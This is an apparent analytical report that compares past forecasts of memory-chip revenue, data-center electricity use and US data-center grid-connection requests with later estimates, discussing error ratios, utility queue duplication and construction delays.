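Memory makers also sell ordinary DRAM and NAND, the flash memory used for storage. According to Bajarin, a public forecast in late 2023 put total memory revenue for 2024 at about $130 billion. Actual revenue was $165 billion, 1.27 times the forecast. A model published in 2024 projected $206 billion in 2025 and $214 billion in both 2026 and 2027.

Bajarin's firm now estimates $230–240 billion for 2025, so the model was too low by a factor of 1.1–1.2 for that year. The firm expects $550–570 billion in 2026 and $800–850 billion in 2027. If those forecasts come true, the model will have been too low by a factor of about 2.6 for 2026 and 3.9 for 2027.

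Neither revenue forecast separates volume from price, but Micron published forecasts of the industry's growth in bits at about the same times. The table compares these bit-growth forecasts with Micron's later estimates, which are still forecasts for 2026.

| Year | Memory | Forecast of growth in bits | Date of forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | DRAM | about mid-teens percent | December 2023 | high teens |
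| 2024 | NAND | somewhat below the low 20s | December 2023 | about 10% |
| 2025 | DRAM | mid-teens | December 2024 | low 20s |
| 2025 | NAND | low double digits | December 2024 | high teens |
| 2026 | DRAM | about 20% | December 2025 | low to mid-20s |
| 2026 | NAND | about 20% | December 2025 | about 20% |

Most of these forecasts were off by a few percentage points, and the largest error was a forecast for NAND in 2024 that was too high. Micron had also slightly underestimated growth in 2023. Adjusted for that, the industry's 2024 DRAM volume was about 5% higher than Micron expected, and its NAND volume was a few percent lower.

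If the $130 billion forecast assumed similar volumes, extra bits explain at most $6–7 billion of the $35 billion miss. The rest came from higher revenue per bit, partly because customers bought more HBM. If the forecaster expected HBM revenue to grow 30%, the rate TrendForce predicted for demand, it would have put the HBM market at about $5 billion instead of $18 billion, which would account for over a third of the miss. Higher prices for ordinary memory would explain most of the remainder.

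Micron's results from early 2024 fit this explanation. In the quarter it reported in March, DRAM revenue rose 21%, with prices up by a percentage in the high teens and bit shipments up by only a low single-digit percentage. Memory makers had cut production during the 2023 slump, and Micron expected its wafer capacity at the end of fiscal 2024 to be more than 10% below its 2022 peak. In December 2023, Micron had predicted that prices would rise throughout the next year.

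The revenue plateau in the long-range model also implied falling prices. If revenue stays flat while the number of bits sold grows 15% a year, the price per bit has to fall by about 13% a year. Memory prices usually fall once factories catch up with demand, and Bajarin says early forecasters treated AI's effect on memory as an ordinary cyclical recovery.

In 2026 prices rose sharply instead. Revenue grows 2.4-fold in a year, from about $235 billion to $560 billion, while volume in bits grows only 20–25%, so revenue per bit nearly doubles. Over 2025 and 2026 together, volume is likely to end up only about 10% higher than it would have with steady 15% growth. Price would account for nearly all of the model's error for 2026.

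Micron's revenue suggests that the 2026 estimate is realistic. Its DRAM revenue reached $31.3 billion in the quarter it reported in June 2026, up 67% from the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2026). A year earlier it was $7.1 billion. Micron expects its DRAM supply to grow only about as fast as the industry's this year, so most of that 4.4-fold increase must come from higher prices. Ansari and Garg (2026), in *Micron postQ*, also cite pricing as a main reason for the record results.

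High prices have not yet brought much new supply, because memory makers must first build new factories. Micron's second Idaho factory should produce its first wafers in late 2028, and its first New York factory should add supply only from 2030. HBM makes the shortage worse because it uses several times as much wafer area per bit as conventional DRAM. In June, Micron told investors it did not know when supply would catch up with demand.

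New contracts may make revenue easier to forecast. Micron has signed 16 agreements that commit customers to buying fixed volumes, generally for three years in the car industry and through 2030 elsewhere. The largest agreements generally set a minimum price and, for existing products, a maximum near the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Once Micron has signed all the agreements it plans, the ones with fixed prices or these maximums should cover about 40% of its revenue.

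The price of ordinary DRAM also affects how much HBM is worth making. In September 2025, HBM sold for almost four times as much per bit as ordinary DRAM but needed three times as many wafers for the same number of bits. Ignoring differences in other costs, if ordinary DRAM prices had risen by about a third, a wafer would have been worth as much used for ordinary DRAM as for HBM. Micron's DRAM prices rose about 20% in the next quarter. HBM makers therefore have good reason to charge more or make less. If the price per bit doubled between 2025 and 2027 while the HBM market grew from $35 billion to $100 billion, the amount of HBM sold would rise by only about 40%.

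## How have forecasts of data-center electricity use held up?

Before the AI boom, the best-known forecasts of data-center electricity use were far too high. In 2016 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) expected US use to stay nearly flat until 2020, but by 2023 it had more than doubled. Some forecasts published since the start of 2024 have been too high and others too low, but by smaller amounts. These forecasts are in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours. A facility that draws a steady gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

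Nobody meters the total. The US has no complete inventory of its data centers, and many utilities only recently began tracking them as a separate kind of customer, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. Researchers therefore estimate past use in much the same way as they forecast it. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, describe Berkeley Lab's method, which is roughly:

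annual electricity use = equipment installed × average power × hours in a year × PUE

PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a building's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and power losses add 50% to what the computers use. An error in any of these inputs changes the "actual" figure.

### Forecasts before the AI boom

In 1999 the analysts Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used about 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy would need half of it within a decade. A Berkeley Lab team that included Jonathan Koomey compared Mills's estimate with measurements and cut it to about one-eighth. Most of the error was therefore already in the estimate of current use. All computing worldwide, including networks, used only about 6% of electricity in 2024, according to *Separating fact from fiction in data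 center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026).

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had better data for its 2007 report to Congress. It estimated that servers and data centers had used 61 TWh in 2006 and projected more than 100 TWh by 2011 if trends continued. Rapid growth was a reasonable assumption, since use had risen 90% between 2000 and 2005, according to the World Resources Institute. But growth slowed sharply, and Berkeley Lab's 2016 estimates imply about 68 TWh in 2011, which gives an error ratio below 0.7 and an annualized error of about 0.92. The recession probably contributed to the slowdown by reducing server purchases. The EPA also modeled scenarios in which better efficiency lowered electricity use, so its projection was partly a warning.

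Some later global projections were much higher. In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler expected data centers to use about 3,000 TWh in 2030, with scenarios from about 1,100 to almost 8,000. The International Energy Agency (IEA) now expects 950 TWh, less than their lowest scenario. Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their use grew 17% that year and would have to grow 44% a year from then on to reach 3,000 TWh by 2030.

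In 2020 Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated in the journal Science that data centers worldwide had used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%. Over the same period the number of compute instances, the separate workloads running on servers, grew 6.5-fold. Electricity use per instance therefore fell by about 20% a year. Forecasters who assumed electricity use would grow in line with demand for computing had missed most of that improvement.

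### Why electricity use stayed flat, and why it stopped

Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, report that processor efficiency at peak output, measured in computations per unit of energy, doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. At that pace, efficiency would improve 8.4-fold from 2010 to 2018, more than the growth in compute instances. The comparison is rough because the number of computations per instance varies, but it shows that improvements of this size could offset several-fold growth in demand.

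Data-center operators also ran more work on each server. Suppose a server draws 100 watts when busy and 50 watts when idle. Two servers that are each busy 10% of the time together draw an average of 110 watts. If one server does all the work, it is busy 20% of the time and draws an average of 60 watts. Software that lets several customers share a machine made this consolidation much easier.

Much of this work moved from companies' own server rooms to large cloud facilities, which also cool their equipment more efficiently. The two servers would require 220 watts in a building with a PUE of 2, while the single server would require 72 watts in a facility with a PUE of 1.2. The same work would use two-thirds less electricity, even without a better processor.

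Operators can't keep repeating these savings. Smith and colleagues estimate that the average PUE in the US fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, and that facilities serving AI equipment already averaged 1.145. Cooling and power losses account for only about 13% of electricity use in those facilities, so eliminating them would save less than the 17% by which global data-center use grew in 2025.

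AI chips and software still improve quickly, but researchers have put the efficiency gains into more computing because larger models performed better, as Koomey and colleagues note, and electricity use has risen. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, as people used AI more and for more demanding tasks. Generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple text query.

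Koomey and colleagues argue that the effect of efficiency on energy use depends on how valuable the cheaper computing is and on what older technology it replaces. They reject the popular claim that efficiency always leads to higher energy use. Data-center electricity use was flat in the years before 2018, which supports their view. But a forecaster now has to predict both how fast efficiency will improve and how much of the improvement people will use for more computing.

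### Berkeley Lab's forecasts for the United States

Berkeley Lab has published national estimates since before the AI boom. In 2016 it forecast that US data-center electricity use would grow only 4% in six years. Its next report, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), found that use had roughly tripled in nine years and gave a wide range for 2028. The table compares both reports with the 2026 update, in TWh. The 2016 report's figure for 2018 assumes steady growth, and the update's figure for 2023 is calculated from its growth rate for 2024.

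| Year | 2016 report | 2024 report | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 70 | 58 | not covered |
| 2018 | about 72 | 76 | slightly below the 2024 report |
| 2020 | 73 | not compared here | not compared here |
| 2023 | no forecast | 176 | about 168 |
| 2024 | no forecast | a range with its low end near 192 | 192 |
| 2028 | no forecast | 325–580 | 464 |

The 2016 forecast came close to the later estimate for 2018 because its starting figure was too high and its growth forecast too low, and the two errors nearly canceled. It implied about 72 TWh for 2018, and the later estimate is 76 TWh, an error ratio of 1.06. The researchers had started from 70 TWh in 2014, which they later cut to 58 TWh. They had expected use to grow by less than 3% in four years, but by the later estimates it grew by about 31%.

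The forecast ended in 2020, before most of the AI boom. Extending its trend to 2023 gives about 74 TWh, but actual use was about 168 TWh, an error ratio of 2.3, or 1.1 per year. A planner who had concluded from the earlier false alarms that data-center electricity use stays flat would have made this mistake.

The range for 2028 is still plausible. From 168 TWh in 2023, use would have to grow 14% a year to reach the low end and 28% a year to reach the high end. In 2024, the only year with complete data, it grew 14%, the rate needed for the low end. Smith and colleagues estimate growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would put the US on course for the middle of the range. But their main shipment data end in the third quarter of 2025, so the faster growth is partly a forecast. The range is also hard to miss because its top is 1.8 times its bottom.

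The update's 2028 figure of 464 TWh is close to the middle of the old range, but several assumptions behind it have changed a lot. Smith and colleagues cut their estimate of GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024. The market researchers who supply their data also reduced their forecasts of 2030 accelerator shipments by as much as half. But each new accelerator uses more power, which offsets some of the reduction. The 2024 report counted only GPUs as accelerators, while the update adds custom chips such as Google's TPUs. The update assumes that all these custom chips go to US data centers, although Google runs some of its TPUs abroad.

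Smith and colleagues also lowered their assumption about how busy AI servers are when they run trained models. The 2024 report assumed 40% of maximum. Industry experts then told the researchers that companies install enough servers for peak hours and leave many underused the rest of the time, so the update assumes a lower figure, rising to only 20% by 2030. If a busy server draws its full rated power and an idle one draws 20% of it, going from 40% to 20% lowers the average draw from 52% of rated power to 36%. This reduces the estimated electricity use of the same number of servers by almost a third.

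The lower figure is uncertain too. Some experts thought idle AI servers might draw as much as half their rated power, because operators keep them ready to respond quickly. When Smith and colleagues raised both idle power and utilization to 30%, their estimate of total US use in 2030 rose by 21%. A recent forecast could therefore appear wrong by that much solely because of how researchers estimate actual use.

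### The IEA's global forecasts

In January 2024 the IEA projected that data centers and cryptocurrencies would use just over 800 TWh in 2026, up from 460 TWh in 2022. Its range was 620–1,050 TWh, and many news reports quoted the high end, saying use could pass 1,000 TWh. The year isn't over, but data centers will use about 560 TWh in 2026 if their use grows by 14–17%.

That outcome excludes cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA had estimated used about 110 TWh in 2022 and would use about 160 TWh in 2026. Without mining, the IEA's estimate for 2022 is about 350 TWh and its forecast for 2026 is about 640 TWh. The next table shows how much the score changes depending on which figures are compared.

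| Comparison | Forecast for 2026 | Likely outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the range, with cryptocurrency | 1,050 TWh | 560 TWh, without cryptocurrency | 0.53 |
| Central forecast, with cryptocurrency | 800 TWh | 560 TWh, without cryptocurrency | 0.70 |
| Central forecast, without cryptocurrency | 640 TWh | 560 TWh | 0.88 |
| Growth since 2022, without cryptocurrency | 1.83-fold | about 1.7-fold | about 0.92 |

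The third row, which is the fairest score for the total, gives an annualized error of about 0.96, so the forecast was only moderately too high. Part of the remaining error comes from the starting figure of 350 TWh for 2022. The IEA later estimated that use was 415 TWh in 2024 and had grown by about 12% a year in the preceding years, which implies about 330 TWh in 2022. The fourth row uses this lower starting figure for the outcome.

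In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centers would use about 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported. A year later the agency raised its projection to 950 TWh. *The IEA Weighs in*, whose author advised on and reviewed the agency's 2025 report, interprets the small change as a sign that the AI boom is holding steady. But the small change doesn't show that the forecast was accurate. The IEA also reports that investment is booming while shortages of chips, memory and grid connections have worsened, and these trends may have offset each other in its projection.

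The only result so far is for 2025. Steady growth from 415 TWh to 945 TWh would have meant 476 TWh that year, and the IEA estimates that actual use was 485 TWh. The error ratio is 1.02, but the forecast looked less than a year ahead and the IEA made both estimates.

Chip deliveries offer a partial check on the IEA's estimate that data centers used about 70 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the combined power rating of all delivered accelerators averaged about 3.4 gigawatts in 2024 and 8.7 gigawatts in 2025. Including the rest of the facility doubles the increase to about 10.6 gigawatts, which would add about 93 TWh a year if every chip ran at full power. This is compatible with the IEA's estimate if some chips were waiting to be installed or ran well below full power, as Berkeley Lab assumes.

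### Other ways to compare the wrong figures

Counting networks and personal devices can change how accurate a forecast looks more than counting cryptocurrency does. Koomey puts data centers at about 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024, a quarter of the share for all computing. Andrae and Edler's highest figure, that communication technology could use up to 51% of the world's electricity in 2030, includes networks and devices, so comparing it with data-center use alone would overstate its error.

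Secondhand reports introduce further errors. The World Resources Institute cites Berkeley Lab's range of 325–580 TWh as a forecast for 2030, but it was for 2028. The wrong date makes the range look too low, because Berkeley Lab's latest central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh. Its latest estimate for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the range. The Star wrote that data centers would use about 3% of the world's energy by 2030, but the IEA's figure is a share of electricity. Electricity supplies about a fifth of the energy that people and companies use, so the share of energy would be well under 1%.

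A forecast of power capacity differs from a forecast of electricity use. Data centers that use 649 TWh a year draw 74 gigawatts on average. Smith and colleagues estimate that these data centers would need grid connections totaling 148 gigawatts, because operators build in spare capacity and rarely use all of it. Someone who assumed that those connections ran at full capacity all year would predict almost 1,300 TWh, twice what the data centers would use.

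### Koomey's case that forecasts run high

Koomey argues that people have overestimated computing's energy use for decades, and advises analysts to check striking claims before repeating them. The forecasts from 1999, 2007 and 2015 fit this argument. In each case, electricity use had been growing fast or demand for computing was rising rapidly, and forecasters underestimated how companies would respond. Koomey and colleagues expect the industry to respond again now that electricity is scarce. They also point out that developers may ask several utilities for power for the same project, and that utilities' forecasts of total demand usually exceeded actual demand between 2009 and 2023.

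Nvidia paid for the 2025 report by Koomey and colleagues, and Koomey also receives funding from AMD, Amazon and Microsoft. These companies benefit if the public worries less about data centers' electricity use. But Koomey also co-authored Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, which found very rapid growth, so he and his colleagues aren't denying the boom.

US electricity use didn't grow between 2018 and 2023, then rose 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, according to Koomey (2026) in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* gives 2.8% and 2% for the same two years. Both sets of figures imply a modest two-year increase of about 4.5–5%. Growth has been concentrated in a few places. In data through July 2026, Koomey found significant recent growth in only one of four large utility areas in Ohio.

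Total US electricity demand is a poor test of data-center forecasts because data centers are still a small part of it. Their use more than doubled between 2018 and 2023, adding about 90 TWh, while total demand stayed flat because other uses fell. US demand grew 2% in 2025, and the IEA attributes about half of that increase to data centers. That half is about 42 TWh, which matches Berkeley Lab's estimate that data-center use grew 22% from 192 TWh. The two groups use similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than meter readings would be.

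At least one recent forecast of data-center electricity use itself has been too low. In 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the electricity industry, published four US scenarios that started at 152 TWh in 2023 and grew by 3.7% to 15% a year. The fastest implied 201 TWh in 2025, compared with Berkeley Lab's partly projected figure of about 234 TWh. That gives an error ratio of 1.16 for the fastest scenario and 1.4 for the slowest. About two-thirds of the fastest scenario's error comes from EPRI's lower starting figure, which may reflect a different definition of a data center. The rest comes from growth, which over the two years was a factor about 5% larger than in that scenario.

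In February 2025, Koomey and colleagues used EPRI's fastest scenario as an upper bound on data-center electricity use. They calculated that even in that scenario, data centers would account for only 25% of the growth in US electricity use between 2020 and 2030 if homes, vehicles and industry switched to electricity quickly. The scenario reached about 400 TWh in 2030, a level Berkeley Lab now expects US data centers to pass by 2028. Berkeley Lab also expects data centers to account for 33% of growth between 2024 and 2030, even though its forecast has other uses growing by about as much in six years as Koomey and colleagues assumed for ten. Data-center use may therefore exceed Koomey's upper bound, though this comparison is between forecasts.

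Koomey's rule was a good guide to forecasts made before about 2015, but applying it to Berkeley Lab's 2016 report or EPRI's scenarios would have increased their errors. It would have improved the IEA's forecast for 2026. National demand will soon provide a better test. Berkeley Lab expects data-center use to grow by 29%, or about 68 TWh, in 2026, which alone would raise total US electricity use by about 1.6%. If total use rises by much less, either other uses must have fallen or Berkeley Lab's estimate is too high.

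## How much of the announced data-center capacity was built on time?

Developers have asked US utilities to connect far more data centers than they are likely to build, and the ones they do build often open late. In Texas, large electricity customers that were due to start between 2022 and 2024 started about seven months late on average, and the data centers among them drew only half the requested power. Forecasts based on such requests are usually too high, unlike most early forecasts of chip sales, which were too low.

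### From a connection request to a forecast

A developer that wants power for a new data center applies to the local utility. The utility puts the request in its interconnection queue, studies how the project would affect the grid, and tells the developer what new equipment would cost and when power could arrive. The developer waits for this information before deciding whether to sign an electricity service agreement, the contract that commits it to paying, according to London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025).

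Utilities have to plan for data centers before developers have signed every contract. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a data center takes two or three years to design and build, a large gas plant about four, and an average overhead transmission line more than ten. A utility's forecast may therefore include a request for 100 megawatts (MW) in 2030 long before anyone has committed money to the project.

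Utilities differ in how much of the requested power they include in their forecasts. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods. AEP Ohio counts only projects with signed agreements. Georgia Power assigns probabilities to each project's location, choice of supplier, opening date and size, then runs thousands of simulations and uses the median. Dominion Energy blends high-growth and low-growth scenarios.

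Some grid operators also adjust the figures utilities send them. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. For its 2026 forecast, PJM (2025) let only projects with firm commitments affect its capacity market, which pays power plants to be available. It assumed that a data center takes at least three years to reach full demand and then uses 70% of its final capacity, unless the utility justified other numbers.

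Texas accepts weaker evidence for a project than a signed agreement. Under rules that followed a 2023 state law, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, must also accept a letter from a utility executive vouching for the project. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, report that the data-center growth utilities expected by 2030 rose from 29.6 to 78.0 gigawatts (GW) in one year. Part of the increase may reflect better reporting, because 17 utilities answered ERCOT's survey in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

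### Why one project can appear in several queues

A developer rarely knows which utility can supply power soonest or most cheaply, so it may apply to several and later withdraw all but one request. Applying to three utilities for a 300 MW data center adds 900 MW to their combined queues. If each utility includes the full 300 MW in its forecast, at least two of the forecasts will be too high, even if the developer builds the data center as planned.

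*The AI bubble may be showing up in an unexpected place* (Levy, 2025) reported that utilities often can't detect duplicate requests because developers keep their other requests secret from competitors. Public-interest groups told federal regulators that PJM had no way to check whether the same project had applied in more than one member utility's territory. They quoted a PJM manager as saying that companies "are pitching the same data centers in different locations". Texas now makes developers disclose their other requests within the state, but not those in other states.

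Nobody has counted how many data-center requests are duplicates, but London Economics International quotes two informed guesses. A former Google engineering director put requests at five to ten times the number of data centers under construction, and a gas-company president expected developers to build only 10% of announced projects. The study's best explanation for the duplicates comes from a former Texas utility commissioner, who said that developers will keep buying places in the queue as long as a place costs less than the option to use it is worth.

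Utilities have little reason to challenge data-center developers' requests for power. A regulated utility that owns power plants and lines earns a return on what it invests, so a higher forecast can justify more investment and more profit. If the data centers never arrive, other customers usually pay most of the cost. Regulators can refuse to let a utility recover spending they consider imprudent, which limits this incentive.

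Utilities reply that their forecasts rest on real commitments. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, expects data centers to more than triple its peak demand by 2030. It told Levy that the projects in its forecast have contracts with financial commitments that often reach tens of millions of dollars. Such contracts are strong evidence that a developer is serious, but even $50 million is less than 0.2% of the cost of a 1 GW data center, which is about $30 billion.

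### How many requests disappear

In 2025 Ohio regulators approved a tariff that makes new data centers pay for 85% of the power they request for 12 years, whether or not they use it. The utility AEP Ohio's queue of requests then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Developers signed new contracts for 5.6 GW, or 19% of the original requests, according to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*.

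The drop in AEP Ohio's queue overstates the error in the forecast. Some of the withdrawn projects may have been real ones that developers moved to states with easier terms. AEP Ohio also had 12.2 GW under contract before the tariff, and its forecast of 2030 demand fell by only about a third.

In May 2026, Georgia Power's pipeline of potential demand for 2032 exceeded 68 GW, about four times the highest demand the utility had ever served. More than 60 GW of that had no binding contract or financial commitment. Developers would have to add over 11 GW a year to build all of it by 2032, but before 2021 the utility connected about 100 MW of large projects a year.

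The total also doesn't show how many projects enter and leave. Bessasparis and colleagues report that expected additions fell by 6 GW in one quarter of 2025 as projects left. Regulatory staff said data centers were mostly "underperforming expectations" because of cancellations, delays and a lower share of projects going ahead. New requests have since more than replaced those losses.

Utilities asked PJM, the grid operator, to add 32 GW of new load to its forecast for 2028. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents household customers, objected that this much capacity would cost about $1 trillion and that the requests matched forecasts for the entire country. PJM estimated that its region had about 40% of US data centers. If that share held, 32 GW in PJM would imply 80 GW nationwide within three years.

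The Texas queue is the largest. In April 2026 ERCOT (2026) was tracking 445.8 GW of requests by large customers for dates up to 2033. About 70% of the projects were data centers.

| Stage in the Texas queue | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning studies approved | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to connect but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
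| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Most of the projects in the last row aren't due yet, so that row is not an error ratio. But ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that ERCOT's preliminary forecast that month included more than 250 GW from large customers in 2032. That raised the forecast peak to 368 GW, over four times the state's record.

In August 2026 the governor of Texas stopped approvals of new data centers until the state had audited every project waiting to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT, the state's grid operator, planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and hoped to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). The audit could show how many of the waiting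 projects are real, but the pause will also delay some of the real ones.

### How much power connected data centers use

Even a data center that opens as planned may use much less power than its developer requested. ERCOT found that data centers due to start between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the power they had requested. Butler (2025), in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, gives what appear to be the underlying numbers. Data centers approved for 2,805 MW had reached a combined peak of 1,397 MW by February 2025, which is also 49.8%. These data centers were already connected, so the figure probably leaves out canceled projects, and the percentage for a whole queue would be lower.

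The table compares this result with other measurements. The figures for all large customers include industrial sites and cryptocurrency miners.

| Customers | Approved or forecast | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas data centers, February 2025 | 2.8 GW approved | 1.4 GW, highest use so far | 0.50 |
| All large Texas customers, April 2026 | 9.1 GW approved | 5.9 GW, highest use so far | 0.65 |
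| All large Texas customers, June 2026 | 8.9 GW approved | 4.0 GW, highest use that month | 0.44 |
| Data centers of PG&E, a California utility | rated capacity | average peak | 0.67 |
| ERCOT's data-center forecast for 2025 | 8.2 GW | 2.8 GW, estimated use at system peak | 0.34 |

The second and third rows cover nearly the same customers, but the ratio falls by a third when the measure changes from each site's highest use ever to its highest use in one month. For June 2026, ERCOT (2026) added up each customer's monthly peak. These peaks came at different times, so the load at any one moment would be lower still.

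Only the last row compares a published forecast with the outcome, and it is the least fair comparison. ERCOT's forecast of 8.2 GW adds up each data center's highest use, while the 2.8 GW is average use in the late afternoon on summer weekdays, when total demand on the grid is highest. The 5.9 GW that ERCOT had recorded by April 2026 is a better match and would give a ratio of about 0.7, but it includes customers other than data centers and may miss older sites that never went through ERCOT's approval process. The forecast was probably too high, but these figures don't show by how much.

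Some data centers use little power because they are new, but older sites can also use much less than their approved connections allow. Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, studied meter readings from 54 Texas sites for ERCOT. At the sites with the longest records, peak use rose for the first year or two and then leveled off at 40–50% of the approved connection. Only six of the 54 were large AI sites, and the sites with the longest records opened before the AI boom, so AI data centers may turn out to use more of their connections.

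A data center may draw half of its approved power because half of its servers never arrived, or because it has all its servers and keeps spare power capacity for safety or future expansion. Computing capacity is missing only in the first case, so a load forecast that was double the actual load doesn't mean that the forecast of installed chips was also double the actual number.

### ERCOT's corrections

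ERCOT now discounts its utilities' figures because of this experience. It delays every new large project by 180 days and counts only 49.8% of the power that data centers request. If a project is supported only by an executive's letter, ERCOT also multiplies its figure by 55.4%. A 100 MW data center with only a letter therefore adds 27.6 MW to the forecast (100 × 0.498 × 0.554). RMI calculates that the adjusted forecast for 2030 includes only 37% of the load that customers requested.

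ERCOT may be subtracting the same shortfall twice. It derived the 55.4% by checking how much of the letter-backed load due in 2024 was running by February 2025. Some of the missing load was probably late or still growing, and the 180-day delay and the data-center discount already account for that.

Rosenberg and colleagues worry that ERCOT's discounts may be too small for later projects. ERCOT measured the discounts on projects due by 2024, but many projects in the queue have start dates between 2027 and 2032 and lack the information needed to verify them. Developers may cancel a larger share of those. The study's forecast is close to ERCOT's through 2027 and grows much more slowly afterward.

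ERCOT also uses different forecasts for different purposes, so any assessment of their accuracy needs to specify the forecast. For transmission planning, ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) dropped the delay and counted contracted projects in full. A contracted 100 MW data center therefore counts as 100 MW when ERCOT plans power lines and about 50 MW when it checks whether Texas will have enough power plants.

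PJM has also started checking its forecasts, and its *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) compares them with peak loads from summer 2025. The utilities that submitted the original requests also report the actual loads, and Boyd (2026) notes that the data may cover more than data centers. Differences in coverage could therefore look like forecast errors.

### Earlier forecasts by utilities

Utilities overestimated growth in electricity demand long before AI. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, planners in the Pacific Northwest expected demand to keep growing 7% a year, as it had for two decades. A public power agency in Washington State began building five nuclear plants to meet the expected demand. Growth slowed after the energy shocks of the 1970s, and the agency finished only one plant and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

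The record since then is more mixed. In *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues compared Georgia Power's forecasts of peak demand with the results. The forecasts made from 2007 to 2016 were consistently too high, while those from 2017 until the early 2020s were much closer. The 2023 forecast rose steeply again, and most of its outcome isn't known yet. As a utility that profits from investment, Georgia Power had the same incentives in both periods, so incentives alone can't explain the errors. The first period began just before a recession that few forecasters predicted.

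Manickaraj and colleagues also tested current forecasts by six southeastern utilities, which imply that data-center capacity will grow 25% a year, from 4.3 GW in 2025 to 13.0 GW in 2030. They ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing a growth rate from 15 published forecasts, and the utilities' figures were higher than the vast majority of the results.

This is weak evidence that the utilities are wrong, because any bias in the forecasts used in the simulations also affects their results. The 15 growth rates run from 7% to 27% a year up to 2030. Only two exceed 22%, which is Berkeley Lab's estimate of how fast US data-center electricity use grew in 2025. The utilities may still be too optimistic about their own region, but simulations based on slower national and global forecasts can't show that.

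### Announced projects and construction delays

Developers announce projects much faster than they finish them. In the year to July 2025, US data-center capacity grew by 13.1 GW, while the capacity under construction or planned grew by 113.1 GW, almost nine times as much, according to the commercial database that Rosenberg and colleagues used.

More than 60% of the data-center capacity originally planned for 2027 was not yet under construction, according to a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis cited by RMI. Developers in Texas say construction there takes 1.5–2.5 years. At that pace, a data center started in June 2026 would open between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, so most of this capacity will probably be late. Some developers hope to build in six to nine months, which would leave time to finish in 2027.

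Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracks 777 projects totaling 190 GW, estimated that up to half of the projects due in 2026 might not open by the end of the year. This is a forecast, and "up to half" could also mean a much smaller shortfall.

Delays have a large effect on forecasts for the next year or two but less on those for 2030. In their main forecast, Rosenberg and colleagues project that projects already announced in Texas will reach 35.8 GW of capacity in 2027. In their low case, which mostly assumes delays of one to two years, the figure is 19.4 GW. Both cases reach 44.8 GW by 2030. The main forecast looks optimistic because Texas alone would add 21 GW in 2027, well above what the whole country added in the year to July 2025. Longer delays or more cancellations would lower the 2030 figure too.

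Long waits for power equipment could cause such delays. London Economics International reports lead times of about three years for large Siemens gas turbines and large transformers, and five years for some transformers. The chief executive of NextEra, a large power company, said the cost of a new gas plant had tripled since 2022 and that gas was a solution for "2030 or later". Local opposition has also delayed or stopped projects.

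Developers also change their plans for business reasons. In April 2025 Microsoft said it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects. It had put three Ohio data centers and part of one in Wisconsin on hold, but said it would keep growing strongly.

Whether a site counts as built on time depends on which announcement it is judged against. In March 2026 Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand their Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and that Meta was in talks to take capacity from the developer, Crusoe. The expansion failed as an OpenAI project, but if Meta takes the capacity, little total computing power may be lost. The cancellation also does not show whether the original buildings opened on time. Large sites open in stages, so a developer can meet its opening date with one building and still be years late with the rest.

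### Can the world make enough chips?

In July 2025 London Economics argued that US load forecasts must be too high because the world couldn't make enough chips to fill the data centers they assumed. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental legal group, commissioned the study and had an interest in the result, since lower load forecasts would weaken the case for new gas plants and pipelines. Utilities have a similar interest in high forecasts.

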